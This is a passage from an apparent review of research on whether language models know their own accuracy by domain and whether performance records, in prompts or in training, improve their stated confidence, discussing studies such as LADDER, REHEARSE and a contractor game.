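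Effort ratings may work because models give them after attempting the task. Akimitsu's models rated the difficulty of economics problems before trying them, and they did this poorly, except for picking out the very hardest. On the same tasks, effort ratings also fall as models get larger, while confidence shows a much weaker and less consistent trend. The tasks are easier for larger models, so effort ratings seem to reflect something about the model as well as the task.

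Even a good confidence rating may work better in some domains than in others. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how informative confidence was in six areas of trivia, and it was least informative in science and technology for all four models tested. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on MMLU. Their average AUROC was 0.098 higher for applied subjects than for the lowest domain. But individual models' profiles across domains were unstable. When the researchers repeatedly split the questions in two, the typical correlation between a model's two profiles was only 0.076.

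### General difficulty and a model's own weaknesses

A model may lower its confidence on a question because it has trouble with such questions, or only because the question looks hard for anyone. Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 leading models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then checked whether two models that differed in confidence also differed in performance.

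The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they expressed doubt. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all the models agreed, confidence had little relation to performance. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models were solving those problems before they stated their confidence. If this is right, a model's confidence may reflect the difficulty of drug interactions without reflecting that it is worse at them than other models are.

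Language models have some knowledge of how well particular AI systems perform. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark, then asked what share of the benchmark the system would get right. Claude's estimate was about as accurate as one made by grading four to eight of the system's answers. Nearly all of this knowledge came from the name. With the same sample questions included in both cases, Claude ranked 81.7% of pairs of systems correctly when given only their names and 82.0% when given the full descriptions.

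This kind of knowledge helps least with the newest systems. GPT-4.1, an older model, ordered pairs of systems correctly 21 points more often than release dates did if the systems came out before its training data ended, but 4 points less often if they came out later. A model is always released after its training data ends, so that data probably contains little or nothing about the model's performance. Shan and colleagues also found that on four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained most of the differences between systems but less than half of the differences between questions.

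### LADDER's profiles

In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models can describe their accuracy in each domain. They put 18 models through 50 sessions of 50 multiple-choice questions each, covering 20 MMLU subjects. After every answer, another language model replied as a user with expertise in three of the subjects. In those three, it usually confirmed right answers and was meant to correct wrong ones. In the other subjects, it mostly asked follow-up questions or politely accepted the answer.

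At the end of each session, Yin and colleagues compared *profiles*, which are lists of estimated accuracies with one figure per subject. The profiles drew on five levels of information:

- **Level 0:** none, so every subject gets 50%.
- **Level 1:** the subject names, from which the model estimates its own accuracy.
- **Level 2:** the session's questions and the user's replies, from which the model or a statistical method estimates accuracy.
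- **Level 3:** the true grades, which a program counts.
- **Level 4:** the accuracies themselves, which the model only has to repeat.

Yin and colleagues tested whether a model can describe its record, which is a step before using that record to set its confidence. The answering model saw only the current question, never the profile.

They scored each profile by *capability boundary fidelity*, or CBF:

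CBF = 1 − average of |estimated accuracy − actual accuracy|

A perfect profile scores 1. For the model that is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of drug questions, three possible profiles score as follows:

| Profile | History | Drug interactions | CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Right difference, both 30 points too low | 60% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Exact | 90% | 50% | 1.00 |

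The constant profile contains no information about the model, but it scores better than one that has the difference between the domains exactly right. A constant guess scores well whenever the true accuracies are near it. A constant 50% scored 0.745 for Mistral 7B, which was right on 41.6% of questions, and 0.570 for GPT-5.5, which was right on 92.8%. To measure knowledge of the differences separately, Yin and colleagues subtracted each profile's own average before comparing it with the truth. The resulting *shape error* is 20 points for the constant profile in the table and zero for the second profile.

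The small number of questions per subject also limits the session scores. Fifty questions over 20 subjects average 2.5 per subject, and Yin and colleagues scored any subject with at least two answers. A model with 60% long-run accuracy in a subject can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on two questions, so a correct estimate of 60% would miss by 29 points on average. For a model with 93% accuracy, the expected miss is about 12 points, so even if it correctly reported its long-run accuracy, it could expect a score of only around 0.88.

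These are the average scores for seven of the models. The last two columns use only the user's replies, either counted separately for each subject or averaged into one figure for all subjects:

| Model and accuracy | Constant 50% | Own estimate, no history | Own estimate from replies | Count by subject | One average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, 95.8% | 0.542 | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.595 | 0.774 |
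| GPT-5.5, 92.8% | 0.570 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.612 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 92.8% | 0.562 | 0.316 | 0.414 | 0.598 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, 90.7% | 0.589 | 0.719 | 0.821 | 0.616 | 0.777 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 90.4% | 0.582 | 0.742 | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 60.6% | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.732 | 0.741 | 0.715 |
| Mistral 7B, 41.6% | 0.745 | 0.677 | 0.638 | 0.734 | 0.691 |

Without any history, 14 of the 18 models beat the constant profile. The four that didn't were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 came close to the best score that could be expected of it.

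DeepSeek underestimated its accuracy by 68 points on average, which puts its estimates near 25%, the score for guessing among four options. But when Yin and colleagues asked the same model about ten categories of MMLU-Pro, it gave estimates between 75% and 95% and was right 86% of the time overall. The first prompt, which told the model to estimate without any history or outcomes, may have led it to give the chance rate. Self-estimates can depend on the prompt as much as on the model's knowledge.

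### Level without differences

Most of the models' success in the table comes from knowing their overall level of accuracy. Yin and colleagues published each model's shape error with all its sessions combined, and compared it with the error of a flat profile, which gives every subject the same figure. The flat profile described relative strengths and weaknesses more accurately than the model's own estimates for 12 of the 18 models. Five models did better than the flat profile, most of them slightly, and one tied. GPT-5.5, one of the five, had a shape error of 4.2 points, compared with 5.1 for the flat profile.

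The estimates for MMLU-Pro make this easier to see. Yin and colleagues asked eight leading models for their accuracy in ten categories and tested them on 15 questions in each. Here are half of the categories for two OpenAI models:

| Category | GPT-5.4 accuracy | GPT-5.4 estimate | GPT-5.5 accuracy | GPT-5.5 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40% | 85% | 93% | 72% |
| Physics | 40% | 84% | 100% | 70% |
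| Business | 47% | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| History | 73% | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| Psychology | 80% | 88% | 80% | 82% |

Across the ten categories, GPT-5.4's accuracy varied by 40 points but its estimates varied by only 8, which is the hard-easy effect at the level of whole subjects. GPT-5.5 gave its three highest estimates for psychology, business and history, where it did no better than elsewhere, and its second-lowest for physics, its best category. With only fifteen questions per category, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the order of GPT-5.5's categories could easily change in a larger test. GPT-5.4's errors of over 40 points in mathematics and physics are too large for sampling error to explain.

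Yin and colleagues also compared models' stated confidence in individual answers on three other tasks: school mathematics, short programming problems, and choosing the right software function to call. GPT-5.4's confidence was within a point of its accuracy in mathematics, 36 points too low in programming and 25 points too high on function calls. Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, since the model scored 97% in mathematics, 81% in programming and 70% on function calls. Of the 16 models with usable figures, 12 were overconfident on at least one of the three tasks and underconfident on another. As with the nurse's model, no single correction would suit all three tasks.

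### Learning a profile from feedback

A session gives the model some evidence about its own accuracy, but most models made poor use of it. Only three of the 18 gave a better profile after reading the user's replies than without any history. GLM-5's score fell from 0.904 to 0.568. Polite replies may have misled the models, because the simulated user often thanked them for wrong answers and asked follow-up questions about right ones.

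The statistical methods also had little data. A simple program searched the replies for clear approval or correction, and found it for only 5% to 16% of the answers, nearly all in the user's three subjects of expertise. That explains why, in 14 of the 18 models, a single average scored higher than four methods that estimated each subject separately. Those methods left a subject at 50% when no usable reply concerned it, which is far too low for a model that is right 90% of the time. The average gave those subjects a sensible figure. When Yin and colleagues improved the program that searched the replies, the average led in 11 models instead of 14.

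The comparison is a little unfair to records by domain, because it sets a single average for all subjects against estimates that start from 50%. None of these methods used shrinkage, which would pull the estimate for a subject with few recorded answers toward the model's own average.

Missing grades lowered the score more than wrong grades did. When all of a model's sessions were combined, counting by subject scored 0.852 on average. Correcting every wrong grade raised this to 0.886. Adding the missing grades then raised it to 1, which was guaranteed because the program was counting the same answers it was trying to describe.

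To find out whether models can add up a record at all, Yin and colleagues gave three of them correct grades for all of 398 questions. Their profiles scored as follows:

| Model | Own summary of correct grades | One average for all subjects | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.995 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.989 | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 1.000 |

The two large models could work out their accuracy in each subject almost perfectly from a long list of grades. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, did worse than a flat average even when given every grade. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is the most striking because it gave the worst profile of any model when it had no history.

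The two large models still depended on the quality of the grades. When Yin and colleagues flipped 30% of the grades at random, GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.715 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 0.760. Random mistakes lower the measured accuracy of strong models most. With 30% of the grades wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time will seem to be right only 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of the time. Counting the grades directly gave almost the same scores as the models did, so the wrong grades caused the drop. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose slightly, to 0.886, probably because its own errors and the wrong grades partly cancelled out.

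At level 4, where the prompt already contained the accuracies, all 18 models, even Mistral 7B, repeated them exactly and scored 1.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how well models predict their own behaviour. Models' predictions from an abstract description had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. Giving a model its measured history raised this to 0.19, but an outside model that read the same history reached 0.28, so models had no advantage in interpreting their own records.

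### Predicting new questions

A profile that describes a model's past answers well may still predict its next ones poorly. Yin and colleagues tested this on six versions of the small open model Qwen, which could use tools while answering. For each subject, they built a record from the first four questions and used it to predict accuracy on the next four. The subject record predicted better than the model's overall accuracy in only two of the six versions. The models' own estimates, made without a record, did so in one.

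Four questions are too few for a fair test. If a model is right 70% of the time on average, its score on four questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 4), or about 23 points. Luck in the four test questions affects every prediction equally. The record by subject also has its own standard error of 23 points, while the overall accuracy is off by the subject's true difference from the average. The record by subject should therefore predict better only if subjects typically differ from the average by more than 23 points. With 100 earlier questions per subject, the threshold falls to just under 5 points, and differences of that size are common in the MMLU results.

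Yin and colleagues also tried to predict the tool-assisted answers from the same models' record without tools. In all six versions, this did 3 to 14 points worse than using the overall accuracy. The record without tools was a poor guide to answers with tools, even for the same model and subjects.

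## Whether models use a record they are shown

A developer who has measured a model's accuracy in the relevant domain still has to make the model's confidence reflect it. The simplest way is to state the accuracy in the prompt. All 18 models that Yin and colleagues tested could repeat accuracies from their prompt, but repeating a figure is much easier than using it to adjust confidence in the next answer.

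A prompt can supply three different things, and experiments on "feedback" or "experience" often mix them:

- A warning about a general tendency, such as "you are usually overconfident". It applies to every question alike, so it would make the nurse's model less confident about drug interactions, as it should be, but also about history, where it is already underconfident.
- A list of past successes and failures, from which the model has to work out how often it was right, and on what.
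- A measured accuracy for the domain of the question, such as "your answers on drug interactions have been right 50% of the time".

### Nine contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first measured how well models predict their own success without any record. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, then had it attempt the tasks in separate conversations. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

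In the second experiment, the models built up a record as they went along. Each one played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row:

1. The model reads a programming task that pays $1 for correct code and costs $1 for incorrect code.
2. In a single reply, it states its probability of success and accepts or declines.
3. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns whether the code passed the tests. If it declines, it never finds out whether it could have done the job.
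4. The next offer arrives with all the earlier offers, submissions and results still in the conversation, along with the model's total profit.

Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They made a trial out of every sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, which gives 2⁹ = 512 trials, so each contract had a 50% chance of being one that the model could do. Because the models had all succeeded or failed on the same tasks, a model needed only to recognize which tasks are hard for all of them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models can recognize their individual weaknesses.

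Barkan and colleagues listed the models' past results in the prompt, asked the models to keep them in mind, and explained that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. They never gave the models an accuracy figure, and a model deciding on its last contract had seen at most eight results.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 made good use of the record. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the share a perfect judge would accept, and its profits rose. Its stated probability of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed well above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its stated probabilities, and it roughly broke even. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also became much more profitable, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet. On the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on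 average.

Declining more work doesn't make money in itself. Since half the contracts are solvable, the average profit per contract is:

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every contract makes nothing on average, and so does one that accepts half of them at random. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones makes 20 cents per contract offered, and a perfect judge makes 50 cents. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve over the nine contracts. It could already distinguish solvable tasks from unsolvable ones to some extent, and accepting fewer tasks let it profit from that ability.

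The model's decisions changed much more than its stated probabilities, and Barkan and colleagues think this is because the models are averse to risk. When the possible gain and loss are equal, someone who only cares about average profit should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. The models followed thresholds quite consistently, but their thresholds were higher than 50%. If a model accepts only above 80%, a small drop in its stated probability from 85% to 78% is enough to make it decline.

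Somebody who claims an 80% chance of winning an even bet and still refuses it may dislike risk, or may not believe the 80%. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence might differ from whatever guides its decision, but they take the orderly thresholds as a sign that it doesn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models wrote the probability immediately before the decision, in the same line. The distinction matters to the nurse, who reads the stated confidence and never sees a decision to decline, because a record could make a model act more carefully while leaving its stated confidence too high.

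Eight results also shouldn't have pulled the stated figures down to 50%. Suppose a model begins by expecting to solve 80% of the tasks and gives this expectation the weight of ten past results. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should be (8 + 4) / 18, or about 67%. Shrinkage therefore justifies some of the remaining overconfidence, but not that of GPT-4.1, whose estimates barely moved. Barkan and colleagues report averages over all 512 trials, which don't show whether models were less confident after seven failures than after one. The same trials could be used to check this. Lower confidence after more failures would be better evidence that a model uses its own record than a general drop in confidence, which the warning alone might produce.

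The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from Llama 3 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues also had to turn off the newer models' reasoning before replying, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it could. There is no known replication with models from late 2026. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models adjust their confidence to difficulty much better than ordinary chat models, so the results might well be different now.

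### Experience without results

A model can also gather evidence about its abilities during a long task, before anybody grades the outcome. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, allowed up to 70 tool calls per problem, and asked for the probability of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on those they went on to fail, so their AUROC increased at first and then fell below its starting value. The reasoning models, this time with reasoning switched on, did no better than the others.

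*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports the same overconfidence. After attempting a set of tasks, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 77%, but it had succeeded at only 22% of them. Models tended to be best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in their work, though they were still overconfident.

Neither experiment shows how models respond to a record, because the models received no results. The same is true of a psychology study that reporters have described as showing that chatbots don't learn from their mistakes. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots on five tasks. In three of them, everybody estimated their total score both before and after the main round. These were 20 rough sketches to identify, 22 trivia questions, and 30 questions about a university that the researchers didn't name.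 The table gives the average size of the error in those estimates, as a number of questions:

| | Sketches, before → after | Trivia, before → after | University, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
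| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. That fits the results of the sketch task, but it was the only task on which people clearly improved. Their gain on the university questions could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Haiku improved both times it took part, and Sonnet improved on trivia.

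In the Psychonomic Society's podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer confirms that during the main rounds nobody told the people or the chatbots which answers were right. Their second estimates therefore depended on how the task had seemed to go. A person may notice that most of the sketches were baffling, but ChatGPT and Gemini were mostly more confident after the task than before it.

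Only the practice round included feedback. Everybody was shown the correct answers to three to five practice questions before making the first estimate. After practising on five sketches, Gemini predicted that it would identify ten of the 20 that followed, but on average it identified fewer than one. If the practice sketches were typical, there was nearly a four in five chance that it had got none of them right. The record was very short and the model is old (Gemini 1.5 Flash), but its prediction apparently took no account of the failures it had been shown.

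### A replayed game

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a longer record and looked at confidence in each new answer. Their method begins with a game of 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question has four options. The model picks one and states a confidence c between 25%, which is a pure guess, and 99%. It then receives a score:

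- if right, 30 × log₂(4c)
- if wrong, 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

An answer given at 25% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer gains only 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The scoring rule is *strictly proper*, meaning that a model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being right, q. If q is 50%, a model that states 50% gains 30 points when right and loses 18 when wrong, for an average gain of 6. A model that states 90% instead loses 16 points on average.

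Fang and colleagues turn the game into text and place it before every later question, without changing the model's weights. For each round, this replay gives the model's chosen letter, its confidence, the correct letter and the score, along with the running accuracy, the running average confidence and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." In their sample, Llama-3.1-8B was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. The prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step.

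The replay therefore contains a list of results, an accuracy score and a warning. But the accuracy was measured on questions about misconceptions, while the test questions came from MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The replay also leaves out the wording of the game's questions, so it doesn't show what kind of question the model got wrong.

Fang and colleagues report that REHEARSE cut ECE by 58%. They also tested its two parts separately, on four models with five random samples of 500 questions from each test set. These are the average ECEs:

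| Model | Neither | Record alone | Reasoning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.231 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.166 | 0.130 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction to reason. The record lowered average ECE by 0.032, or about 10%, on its own and by a further 0.036 when added to reasoning. Each of these is roughly a fifth of the total reduction of 0.181.

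Reasoning helped mainly by producing better answers, raising average accuracy from 63.5% to 77.8%. Llama's results on school mathematics show this most clearly. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so we can work out roughly how confident it was:

- With neither part, it got 12.8% right and was about 96% confident.
- With the record alone, it got 11.8% right and was about 89% confident.
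- With reasoning alone, it got 85.1% right and was about 98% confident.
- With both, it got 82.2% right and was about 93% confident.

Reasoning raised the model's accuracy nearly to the level of its confidence, which hardly changed. Showing the model its record lowered its confidence by five to seven points. This was a real effect in the right direction, but without reasoning, its confidence needed to fall by more than 80 points to match its accuracy. If the model had used its 65% accuracy in the game as a starting point, its confidence would have fallen by about 30 points.

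Asking for step-by-step thinking did not improve the calibration of o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, the two models that already reason before answering. The record alone gave them a lower ECE than the reasoning instruction alone, but it also reduced their AUROC, from 0.720 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.721 to 0.692 for gpt-oss-20B. Their confidence became slightly better calibrated but worse at picking out the wrong answers. In the two weaker models, the record improved both measures. Feedback also had mixed effects in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), where models had to remember which items they had imagined and which they had perceived. Telling them how they had done on the previous item lowered their confidence overall, but it also inverted the link between confidence and accuracy.

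A record from the wrong domain can also make calibration worse. On school mathematics, gpt-oss-20B was right 93.5% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.011. Adding its record from the misconceptions game raised its ECE to 0.049. The record helped on the same questions when the model was also told to reason, so we shouldn't give this one result too much weight. Still, we would expect this error from a warning that is applied regardless of domain.

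Two further tests suggest that the replay's general message influenced the models much more than its figures did. Fang and colleagues found that, for Llama and Gemma, a game of 10 rounds often worked about as well as one of 50. An accuracy of 65% measured over 10 rounds has a standard error of 15 points, so a model that relied on the figure should have done noticeably worse with the shorter game. Fang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the replay captures a stable disposition of the model. A game of 100 rounds made Llama's calibration on MMLU-Pro worse, perhaps because the long text weakened the message's effect.

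They also replaced the scoring rule with a simpler one, in which a right answer earns c − ¼ and a wrong answer loses the same amount. They describe both rules as strictly proper, but the simpler one isn't. Its expected score is (2q − 1)(c − ¼), which rises with c whenever q is above one half, so a model that is right 60% of the time would score best by always stating 99%. Even so, the replay from the faulty game worked nearly as well, with an average ECE only 0.011 higher. The score's incentives seem to have mattered little compared with the plain statement that the model was overconfident.

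Fang and colleagues didn't test a false record, such as another model's game or a game with random grades, so a single sentence of warning might have done as much as 50 rounds of results. Their prompt also asked the models to report confidence honestly and to adjust it if it had been too high or too low, which the baseline prompt did not. A more selective record may do better. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that including five similar past examples in the prompt reduced ECE by 4.7%, though one model was judging another's answers.

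### Giving the record to another model

Instead of relying on the answering model to interpret its own results, a developer can have a second model read them and write better instructions. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, did this for GPT-4.1:

1. GPT-4.1 answers a set of questions from one task, stating its confidence in each answer.
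2. A program grades the answers and calculates the accuracy, average confidence and Brier score.
3. A language model diagnoses each wrong answer, including whether the confidence was too high, and a clustering step groups the failures that recur.
4. An optimiser, such as GPT-5, reads this report together with the earlier ones and rewrites GPT-4.1's prompt.
5. After several rounds, the researchers keep the prompt with the best combination of task score and Brier score on separate questions.

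The record here comes from the task in question, which is an advantage over REHEARSE. But GPT-4.1 receives only the instructions that the optimiser wrote after reading the record, not the record itself.

With GPT-5 as the optimiser, accuracy on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, rose from 55.5% to 68.4%, and the Brier score fell from 0.438 to 0.241. On Formula, a set of specialist calculations, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 84.0%, and the Brier score fell from 0.272 to 0.129. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that confidence signals improve calibration.

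Much of this improvement comes from better answers. If a model is always completely certain, its Brier score equals its error rate. GPT-4.1 started close to that on HotPotQA, with an error rate of 0.445 and a Brier score of 0.438. If it had stayed just as certain, the drop in its error rate to 0.316 would alone have lowered its Brier score to about 0.316. By this estimate, better answers explain about two thirds of the improvement on HotPotQA and four fifths of it on Formula. The rest seems to come from better confidence. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the HotPotQA prompt, GPT-4.1 finished with an error rate of 0.342 and a Brier score of 0.326, so it was still nearly certain of almost every answer.

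Fatahi Bayat and colleagues don't report Brier scores for a version without the calibration feedback, which would show how much the feedback contributed. On HotPotQA and the mathematics questions, the prompt changes followed by gains included instructions to check the answer as well as changes concerning confidence, and the researchers treat these links only as associations. They also gave confidence feedback to an existing optimiser, GEPA. This improved the Brier score on HotPotQA with all four optimising models, but brought no gain in mathematics with GPT-5-mini.

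### A direct test

None of these experiments gave the answering model its measured accuracy in the domain of the question. Searches of preprints turned up no study that does all three of the following: tells the model this accuracy, uses false or shuffled rates as a control, and scores the confidence in each answer. The MIRROR benchmark found no benefit from showing models their scores, so such a study might not find one either.

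The closest design concerns somebody else's record. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model considers a two-option question about latitude, then learns what a second model answered and how accurate that model is on such questions. The researchers vary this accuracy from 50% to 100% and compare the change in confidence with Bayes' rule. For example, if a model is 70% sure of an answer and an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time disagrees, the odds fall from 7 to 3 to 7 to 12, or about 37%. The same approach would work with a model's own accuracy:

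1. Count the model's accuracy in several domains, and set aside new questions from each.
2. Have the model answer the new questions once, without a record, and keep those answers.
3. In fresh conversations, show each question with its answer and ask for a confidence. Repeat this with no record, with a general warning, with the model's overall accuracy, with the true accuracy for the domain, and with the accuracies swapped between domains.
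4. Score the confidence within each domain as well as overall.

If the answers are fixed, a prompt cannot raise the scores by improving the answers, as REHEARSE and the rewritten prompts did. Swapping the true rates between domains is better than inventing false ones, because the numbers and their average stay the same and each number is just assigned to the wrong domain.

The nurse's model shows how the results would tell different reactions apart. Its true rates are 90% for history and 50% for drugs, so the swapped prompt gives 50% for history and 90% for drugs:

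| How the model reacts | Brier score, true rates | Brier score, swapped rates | AUROC among drug questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rates, states 70% everywhere | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Takes any record as a warning, states 60% everywhere | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Copies the rate for the domain | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Starts from the rate, adjusts drug answers for familiarity | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.8 |

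A model that only becomes more cautious would score the same with the true rates as with the swapped ones, while a model that uses the domain rate would do well with the true rates and badly with the swapped ones. The last column shows whether the model copies the rate or combines it with the case signal. If true rates help and swapped rates do little damage, that would suggest that the model already has some information about where it is weak and discounts figures that don't fit, which is reasonable when the record is false.

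Researchers could measure the effect more finely by showing the model different past accuracy figures for the same question, such as 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and seeing how much its confidence changes with them. They wouldn't need to grade any answers for this part.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a shuffled control in training, comparing a small Gemma model trained on real confidence targets with one trained on the same targets in shuffled order. When tested on MMLU, the shuffled version mostly wrote long explanations, and the researchers could read an answer from only 66 of its 498 replies. A test that puts false accuracy rates in the prompt would also need to count unusable replies, in case the false rates change how the model answers as well as how confident it is.

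## Whether training can build the record into confidence

When developers put a model's accuracy record in the prompt, the model must work out how to use it, and models often seem to take it as a general warning. Developers can instead grade many of the model's answers in advance and train it to state confidence that fits the grades. Each training example needs a *target*, the confidence that the developers treat as correct for that question, and the choice of target largely determines what the model can learn.

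### Accuracy by type as the target

The most direct way to teach a model its track record is to use its accuracy on each type of question as the target for its confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, did this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They generated arithmetic questions for 21 tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, and split each task into types by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. They trained GPT-3 on 100 questions from each of about 100 types, mostly addition and subtraction. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, every question of that type had a target of 30%, including the ones it had answered correctly. The answers stayed fixed, so training could only change the confidence.

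Lin and colleagues point out that confidence targets based on a model's accuracy on a type of question can be wrong for individual questions. "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications.

To see what each kind of target teaches, suppose that training penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence c and the target. The nurse's model is right on 50% of drug questions:

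- With accuracy by type, every drug question has a target of 0.5. The penalty (c − 0.5)² is lowest at 50%, whether the question looks familiar or not.
- With right-or-wrong targets, 40 of the 50 familiar questions have a target of 1 and the other 10 have a target of 0. The average penalty, 0.8(1 − c)² + 0.2c², is lowest at 80%. For the unfamiliar questions it is lowest at 20%.

If a model learned perfectly from targets set to its accuracy in each domain, it would state that accuracy and ignore everything else about the question. Training it on whether each answer was right or wrong rewards it for using anything that separates right answers from wrong ones, including the domain.

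Right-or-wrong targets are noisy, and Ulmer and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over similar questions. If the chance of a right answer is 80%, a single grade has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the average of 100 grades has a variance of 0.0016. With limited training data, a steady target that is slightly wrong can work better than a noisy one that is right on average.

Lin and colleagues tried both kinds of target and tested them on two new sets of questions. The first had several acceptable answers, as in "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3 did much better on these than on the training questions, with a median accuracy across types of 65% instead of 21%. The second set consisted mostly of multiplication and division, which GPT-3 found harder than the training questions. The gap in the table is the average difference between confidence and accuracy:

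| Source of confidence | Brier score, several answers | Gap, several answers | Brier score, multiply and divide | Gap, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated figure, trained on accuracy by type | 0.220 | 16 points | 0.155 | 19 points |
| Probability of "true", trained on right or wrong | 0.337 | 38 points | 0.117 | 7 points |
| Token probability, no training | 0.374 | 34 points | 0.104 | 9 points |
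| One fixed figure for every question | 0.341 | 31 points | 0.153 | 9 points |

Neither target was better on both tests. Training on accuracy by type gave the best results on the questions with several answers, but on multiplication and division it did no better than one fixed figure taken from the training set. The researchers also read one kind of confidence from the model's words and the other from a token probability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the target. They suspect the right-or-wrong version did badly on the questions with several answers because it was harder to keep from overfitting.

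The researchers also checked whether GPT-3 had merely learned a few rules about difficulty. They fitted a simple formula to the same targets, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format, so it is close to a table of accuracies by question type. On multiplication and division, the formula's Brier score was 0.177 and GPT-3's was 0.127. On the other test set, the scores were 0.297 and 0.290. GPT-3 therefore seems to have learned more than the formula, though by this measure the advantage is clear only on multiplication and division. GPT-3's scores in this comparison also differ from those in the main results, and it is unclear why.

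### Repeated attempts at each question

A developer can make the target more specific by recording how often the model succeeds on each question. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience*, asked a model every training question many times, rewording the question and shuffling and relabelling the options, and measured the share of attempts that were right. They then trained the model on correct answers followed by that share, such as "My confidence is 61.5%". For questions that the model never got right, they used a wrong answer with a confidence of 0%, and set up the training so that the model wouldn't learn the wrong answer.

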